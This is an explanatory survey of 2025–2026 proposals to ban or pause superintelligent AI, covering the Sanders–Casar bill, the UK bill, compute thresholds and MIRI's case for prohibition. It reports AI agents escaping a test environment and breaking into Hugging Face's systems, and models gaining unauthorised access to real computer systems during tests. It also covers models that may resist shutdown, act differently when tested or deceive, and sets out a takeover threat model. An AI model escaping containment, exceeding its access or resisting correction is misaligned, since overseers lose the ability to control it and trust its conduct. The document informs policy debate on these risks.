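# Laws against superintelligent AI: the argument that restricting research backfires, and the alternatives

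## Superintelligence, who is building it, and how it reached legislatures

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across most cognitive domains, from mathematics and programming to planning and persuasion. No one has built it yet. Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed laws that would ban it or pause research toward it. Critics argue that such laws would restrict only the developers who obey them, leaving the work to less cautious ones.

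"Superintelligence" has no settled meaning in politics. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses it to mean a system that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Drafters of bills have written their own definitions, some based on dangerous abilities rather than general intelligence. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that artificial intelligence as a whole would be renamed "super intelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

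### Today's models and the problem of control

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data and produce answers, code and plans. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Their abilities are uneven. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents inside the company, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A superintelligent system would have few such weak spots, and its owner could run many copies of it at once, each working faster than a person.

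Some researchers think such a system could escape human control, and their reasons start with how AI is trained. Developers use a computer to adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can test the model but only partly understand it, and it may score well for reasons they never intended. While models are weaker than people, someone can usually notice such a fault and retrain the model. But people might not understand a superintelligent model's work well enough to judge it. The model might also resist correction, because switching it off or changing its aims would hinder almost any goal it was pursuing.

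Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims match what people want. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports posts from September 2026 in which two senior Anthropic employees described the state of that work. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI.

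These numbers are judgements, with no record of past cases to check them against. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people giving the loudest warnings as a small world whose premises remain hotly contested. Some sceptics also suspect companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply instead that more capable models mostly follow their users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they fail to. That reply concerns models that people can still check, so it does not settle what would happen with a system beyond human understanding.

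### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable general AI models. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which developers measure in operations or chips. Tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, must run together for weeks or months in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. The work also needs engineers who can keep such a run from failing, and few people have done this. Above all, it needs money well before any revenue arrives. The stock offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in September 2026 indicate the scale of the sums. Nolan reported a possible valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic and a target above $1 trillion for OpenAI.

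These costs confine frontier development to a few companies, mainly in the United States and China. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers have money and staff, but the US government limits their access to the best chips, many of which come from the American company Nvidia. These limits have shifted with politics. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said that it had halted shipments of the chip to China. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted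 chips in data centres abroad.

Skilled labour may not stay scarce because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that if a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, the next model could arrive sooner and take over more of the work, so the one after that could arrive sooner still. Each round would leave people less time to check a model before it helps to build its successor. A weaker version, in which people direct the research and AI does a growing share of it, is already under way.

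### What AI can do in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can finish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, most of them in software, half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's figures from its own research are lower but also rising. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says humans remain central to the work, but when its researchers were asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer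 was 30% of their team's compute.

How much this speeds up AI research as a whole is harder to establish. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. That puts Anthropic close to a threshold it had set for itself, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic had said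 it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

The 80% figure is much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers must largely take the estimate on trust. Staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but those answers came from informal polls and interviews. If the answers are even roughly right, a researcher's personal output must be a poor guide to the pace of the whole company, which has roughly doubled. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good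 and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the inference.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broader objection that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messy. The gap between METR's figure of 27 hours and OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours supports this. That is a reason to doubt forecasts that predict superintelligence by extrapolating a benchmark curve, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait, since OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks at least doubled in seven months.

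### From an open letter to Congress

Public campaigning for a halt began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted developers and independent experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but companies carried on training and no government imposed the moratorium.

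FLI tried again on 22 October 2025 with a shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but not on the next generation of models. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted the unusual range of signatories, including Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, and the number of signatories has since passed 134,000.

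The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot and reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside such environments. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

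In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. ANI's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies on the pace of development more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning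 About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont responded by promising legislation, and before the end of the month he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Meanwhile, the heads of several AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

Polls show wide unease about AI, but they are weaker evidence of support for a ban than campaigners suggest. In a national survey that FLI released with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone who did not back unregulated development, and many of them may want only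 ordinary safety rules. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% said that AI is developing too fast, a view people can hold while opposing any ban.

AI then became an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills. Because the poll combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills or water use, which does not show what they thought about superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

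Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027. They cannot pass a ban with these majorities alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight and encouraged the industry to police itself, and an accord he signed in September with the heads of the largest AI companies is voluntary. Some Republicans have joined Democrats on bills to slow AI down, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain.

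### Ban, pause, licence and pacing

People in the debate often use these four words loosely, but the four kinds of restriction differ in what a developer may still do and in what ends them.

| Measure | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban (prohibition) | The law forbids developing or deploying a kind of AI | No end date |
| Pause (moratorium) | Some AI development halts | On a set date, or when a condition is met |
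| Licence | A developer needs an authority's permission before training or deploying a model | The requirement stands; the authority decides case by case |
| Pacing | Capabilities improve more slowly, but development continues | When the agreement or rule behind it lapses |

The 2025 statement uses the word "prohibition", but its two conditions for lifting the measure make it a pause by the definitions above. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. That description is closer to a licence. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced systems until federal rules exist, and then require federal approval before deployment. An argument about what happens when a restriction is lifted therefore applies to the bill's pause but not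 to its ban. Pacing is the mildest of the four. In September, for example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, but did not ask it to stop.

There are four positions in the debate. Supporters of prohibition want the law to forbid anyone to build a superintelligent system because, they argue, no one knows how to control one. Opponents of restriction argue that a ban or pause would stop only the developers who comply, and others who accept a higher chance of catastrophe would take the lead. Supporters of regulation without a ban would let frontier development continue if developers follow safety standards and accept outside checks. Those who favour slowing or redirecting research want companies and governments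 to agree on a pace, and want more money put into technologies that protect people from dangerous AI.

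## The bills that would ban superintelligence or pause its development

The broadest of the proposed restrictions is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and a wider class of systems that might lead to it. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, they said in September that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both chambers, which it has since done.

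### How the definition of superintelligence changed

The sponsors published two definitions of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

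The sponsors had narrowed the definition of superintelligence by the time they introduced the bill. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of their press release, defines it as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one that can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that only equals people no longer meets the first test. The release also omits the clause about easy modification, which could have covered many models below human level, because developers can often raise a finished model's abilities with further training or better tools. The word "undermining", which might have covered a system that writes effective propaganda if read broadly, is also missing.

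The later definition is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but neither the summary nor the release specifies which humans a system must outperform. The best models of 2026 already do better than an average adult at programming, translation and most school subjects, so a court that compared them with the average adult might find that they are superintelligent. Compared with the best specialist in each field, the same models still fall short in many fields. FLI's definition avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform all humans. "Most domains" is similarly unclear, since whether a system qualifies could depend on whether office work counts as one domain or is split into fifty occupations.

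The test about destroying or disempowering humanity does not require general intelligence. A system that could disable power grids or design a pandemic virus might meet it while being useless at most other work. No one can safely check whether a system could destroy humanity, so prosecutors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as its scores on hacking tests. Its ability to do so would also depend on which networks and laboratories it could reach.

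### Precursor traits and forbidden acts

A separate clause covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have what the bill calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five, which are the capacity to:

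- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions in order to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands. On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave this as an example of a dangerous ability that would bring a system under the ban.

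AI research and self-modification are plausible routes to superintelligence. Weapons design is dangerous in itself, but a system could become very good at it without improving at anything else. The bill gives all these abilities one label, so it would outlaw some systems as steps toward superintelligence and others only because they are dangerous.

According to Reason, no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of the traits. The ban on funding would cover investors and grant-makers, and the ban on possession could cover a university or a hobbyist who had downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill also counts use inside a company as deployment, which matters because developers use their most capable models internally before the public sees them, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin during that internal use.

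### The pause and the new department

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports from the bill's section-by-section summary that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. Frontier developers passed this threshold years ago. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice that number of operations. The pause would therefore stop work on new frontier models and on many less advanced ones.

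The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition has a deadline. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and officials would have to write rules that survive court challenges. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause, perhaps without meaning to, by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by rushing through weak rules.

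After the pause, the bill would set up a licensing scheme. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. The department, with advice from a board of scientists, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

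The power to supervise the removal of a capability is hard to reconcile with the precursor clause, because removal takes time and the clause forbids the developer to possess the system in the meantime. A grace period would solve this if the law stated how long it lasted and whether the developer could keep using the system during it.

### Penalties and the search for foreign agreement

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Developers worth a trillion dollars could afford most fines, so the threat of dissolution would give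 them a stronger reason to comply. But officials might hesitate to use it against a company whose products millions of people rely on.

Reason criticizes the bill because its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarding it. A law that punished only intent would catch almost no one, because developers seldom set out to build a model that deceives people or breaks into computers. They train a more capable model and then discover what it can do. The harder problem is that a developer can nearly always foresee some chance that the next model will show one of the six traits, so the law would have to specify how large a chance is too large.

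The ban would take effect whether or not other countries adopted one. The new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls and coordination with allies. In an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, Sanders compared the task to Cold War arms control, noting that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Their objection depends largely on whether a national ban would help China.

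### Other bills in Britain and the United States

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a similar bill in the UK, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a law that would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK and "monitor and restrict" its precursors, which the American bill would outlaw. It would also put the UK on a path to leading negotiations for an international agreement. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speaker at the bill's introduction who called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

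The government has declined to back the bill, and bills from individual members seldom become law without government support. Even if it passed, its direct effect would be modest, because most frontier training happens in the United States and China. It would matter more as an example for other countries. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

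Representative Ro Khanna of California has a separate proposal, the Human Control Over AI Act. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Other bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would regulate developers without a ban.

Casar has also proposed a narrower measure than the September bill. In early November, a day after METR published its study of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview that appeared on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" against RSI an important priority for the new Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it. The restriction would be a pause, since it would apply "until we have better control on the situation". Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September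 bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A narrow bill would have to define the term and specify whether the process is lawful when people direct the AI researchers.

The oldest of the American proposals restricts data centres rather than AI models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site would count if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count if its peak power exceeded 20 megawatts and it had equipment typical of AI work (liquid cooling or racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each). This physical test would stop an owner from escaping the law by describing an AI site as something else.

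To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass, in addition to safety rules, laws that share AI's economic gains with workers, prevent job losses, protect household electricity bills and the environment, and let local communities reject a data centre. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites remarks by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favour of slowing down, but both had made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. The bill responds to that condition with a ban on selling chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at present would probably mean nearly every country.

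The moratorium would limit how fast compute grows, but existing data centres could keep training models. They already have ample capacity to train the models that the September bill would pause. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them. Together they would complete 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

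| Proposal | What it would stop | How violators would be dealt with | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait, permanently; models above 10^25 operations until rules exist | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | In Congress since 23 September; not passed |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Superintelligence in the UK, with limits on its precursors | Not described in ControlAI's outline | In Parliament; no government support |
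| Casar's narrow ban | Recursive self-improvement, until people have better control of it | Not yet specified | Proposed for the Congress that opens in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres, until Congress passes a set of other laws | No criminal penalty; inspections, subpoenas and conditions on future permits | In Congress since 25 March; not passed |

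### Whether the precursor clause outlaws today's models

Reason argues that the September bill would ban systems for what they could do, rather than for any harm they have done, and that the ban would already cover leading models. The evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, so by the sponsors' account the bill would make it a crime to possess some of the models that frontier developers now use.

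The sponsors largely intend this. In the same release, Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities other than superintelligence, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The sponsors' office also argued that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would halt development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic had promised to pause or delay its models if its safeguards were not sufficient for them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. He rejected the idea that companies should set limits according to their own tolerance for risk, saying that "is not how this works in any other industry".

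Laws often ban things for what they could do. Many countries, for example, punish unlicensed possession of explosives or dangerous pathogens before anyone gets hurt. The objection about wording is stronger, because the bill's text does not match Casar's description. The text covers AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", but also AI that "greatly accelerates" research, which may only be helping researchers. Loose wording could also defeat the sponsors' purpose, since American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and tend to resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

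Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fears and praised them for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

### The wording applied to three cases

The sponsors most clearly have in mind a coding model that helps to build other AI models. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Those systems have the trait if "automate" means doing a substantial part of the work, but no current system has it if the word means doing all of it. "Greatly accelerate" is just as unclear. METR found that the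 pace of progress on Anthropic's benchmarks had roughly doubled, and even Reason accepts that people could debate whether this is enough.

A drafter could replace these words with a number, such as a share of research tasks or a multiple of the previous pace. But measuring either requires data that the developer holds, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. The result would also depend on who used the model. A company with ample compute and experienced staff might double its pace with a model that did little for a small start-up, and the drafter would have to decide whether the start-up's copy was legal.

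A protein-design system raises the opposite problem. It is plainly not superintelligent, because although it may beat every human at proposing new proteins, for example as drugs, it can do nothing else. The pause would also miss most such systems. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. But the precursor clause could still cover them, because, as Reason describes it, the clause applies to any system that shows one of the traits. Software that designs a protein to bind to a human cell could also help someone design a toxin that does the same, so it might "uplift" the design of a biological weapon.

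Casar has praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but the sponsors also cite AI's ability to create new viruses as a reason for the bill. The same software can be used for both. A more exact clause would depend on how much a system adds to what a trained biologist could already do with public tools, and would name a test for measuring it. Otherwise a prosecutor could argue that any useful biology software gives some uplift.

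The wording causes the most trouble for safety researchers who test whether models deceive people. Their work needs deceptive models, so they sometimes train a model to deceive to see whether their methods can detect it. Under the wording that Reason describes, a researcher who did this would be developing or possessing a forbidden system, and the foundation paying for the work would be funding one. The recklessness requirement would not protect the researcher, who knows what the model does.

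It would also give developers a reason to test less, because thorough testing produces evidence of their own violations and makes it harder to deny that they knew of a risk. The sponsors presumably do not want this, since they would have the new department monitor models for dangerous capabilities, which requires testing. A law could exempt registered laboratories, as laws on dangerous pathogens do. It would also need a narrower definition of "deceive", because a poker program bluffs and a chatbot may lie in a mystery game at the player's request.

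### Compute, cost and tested capability

Much of this uncertainty comes from relying on capabilities, which people often discover only after building a model. Compute is easier to use in a criminal law. Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the electricity they use.

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needed 9 × 10^25 operations when the law passed would need only 10^25 two years later, and would soon drop below the threshold. Some capable models are already below it. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks. It used 37 billion parameters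 to process each fragment of text and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per fragment, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the bill's threshold. Developers can also get more ability from less training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by giving a finished model more computing time to work on each problem.

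Drafters of international rules face the same difficulty. Scher (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that the proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that new development methods could weaken it. Officials could lower a threshold every year or so to keep it current, but developers would then face a criminal law whose scope officials could change, and each reduction would apply the law to more universities and small companies.

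A cost threshold protects those smaller developers more directly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. But a fixed sum buys more compute each year as chips improve, so a threshold based on cost alone loosens even faster than one based on compute. Companies could also argue about whether to count salaries, failed runs or chips they already own. A cost threshold would also miss a cheap modification that gives an existing model a dangerous ability, and anyone who had stolen a finished model.

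Capability tests measure what the sponsors fear more directly than the other two thresholds do, and they could catch a small model that both of those miss. But a developer must build at least part of a model before anyone can test it, and by then it may already have escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Tests can also miss abilities that users may later draw out with better instructions or tools, and a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

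A law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to test their systems instead of punishing them for what the tests find. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill (text at congress.wiki), would set up a federal evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy advanced systems unless they meet its requirements. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a company preparing for a trillion-dollar stock offering might treat as a cost of business. Even so, developers would have no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

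The Sanders–Casar bill defines its pause by compute and its bans by capabilities. Applying the precursor clause only above 10^25 operations would exempt most protein-design systems and every poker program, but also a small model that had learned AI research from a larger one. A law could cover that model without banning ordinary biology software by requiring notice to the government above a low compute threshold and banning only the systems that fail specified tests. Researchers would still need an exemption to study the systems that fail.

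## The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence admit that it has drawbacks. Scher and three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff have studied the control of advanced AI for two decades. They concede that the treaty they drafted would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, and hurting industry and financial markets. They still want it because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

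Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the starkest case for prohibition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in The Decoder, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). Many supporters of a ban are less certain, and some argue that even a much lower chance of catastrophe would justify it.

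### No one knows how to control a superintelligence

MIRI's position statement *The Problem* compares training with evolution to explain why a model may end up with aims that its developers never chose. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which kept them well fed when food was scarce and now leads them to eat junk food. A model might likewise acquire an aim that happened to produce good scores in training, and pursue it in harmful ways once it had more power.

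Tests might not reveal such an aim, since a model that has no chance of seizing power has good reason to behave well. MIRI likens such tests to judging whether someone would abuse high office by watching them play a board game. Developers would not learn whether their methods worked until the model had a real chance to take over, and by then they might be unable to correct it.

Some companies hope that AI will do the alignment research for them. OpenAI set up a team for this in July 2023, admitting that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Scher calls the plan an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

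This premise has strong support as a description of the present, including from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Experts disagree much more about whether researchers could find a method in time. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasting group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but the current path does not allow enough.

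### Competing companies will not wait for a solution

Each company has reason to think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. According to Scher, for example, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that shortly before Sanders spoke in the Senate on 2 December, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. MIRI expects little from such decisions because a voluntary halt "does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead".

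Sanders concludes that the law must stop everyone at once. When he launched the September bill, Common Dreams reported, he said that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes rather than ease off the accelerator. In December he said that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies develop a product that experts say could wipe out humanity. The comparison works for companies under American law, but Congress cannot shut down a developer in another country. Foreign competitors could ignore an American ban just as domestic ones could ignore a voluntary halt.

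### The loss would be total and permanent

MIRI illustrates the danger with the chess program Stockfish, which takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hatred. A superintelligence with almost any aim would likewise gain from acquiring resources and removing rivals. People need many of the same resources and could build a rival system. As a lower bound on a superintelligence's abilities, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, or about 200 years of thought each week. It accepts that their technology would advance more slowly than their thinking, because they would have to wait for physical experiments.

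Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Nuclear weapons cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist shutdown, yet avoiding nuclear disaster has still taken some luck. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that today's leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance about superintelligence.

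No one has calculated that the danger is high, either. The scientists of 1945 could work from measured physics, whereas the claim that a superintelligence would defeat all of humanity relies mainly on analogy. The case for prohibition depends heavily on that claim, because if people could recover from a failure, they could learn from it and try again, as they do with other technologies.

### Scientific agreement and public consent

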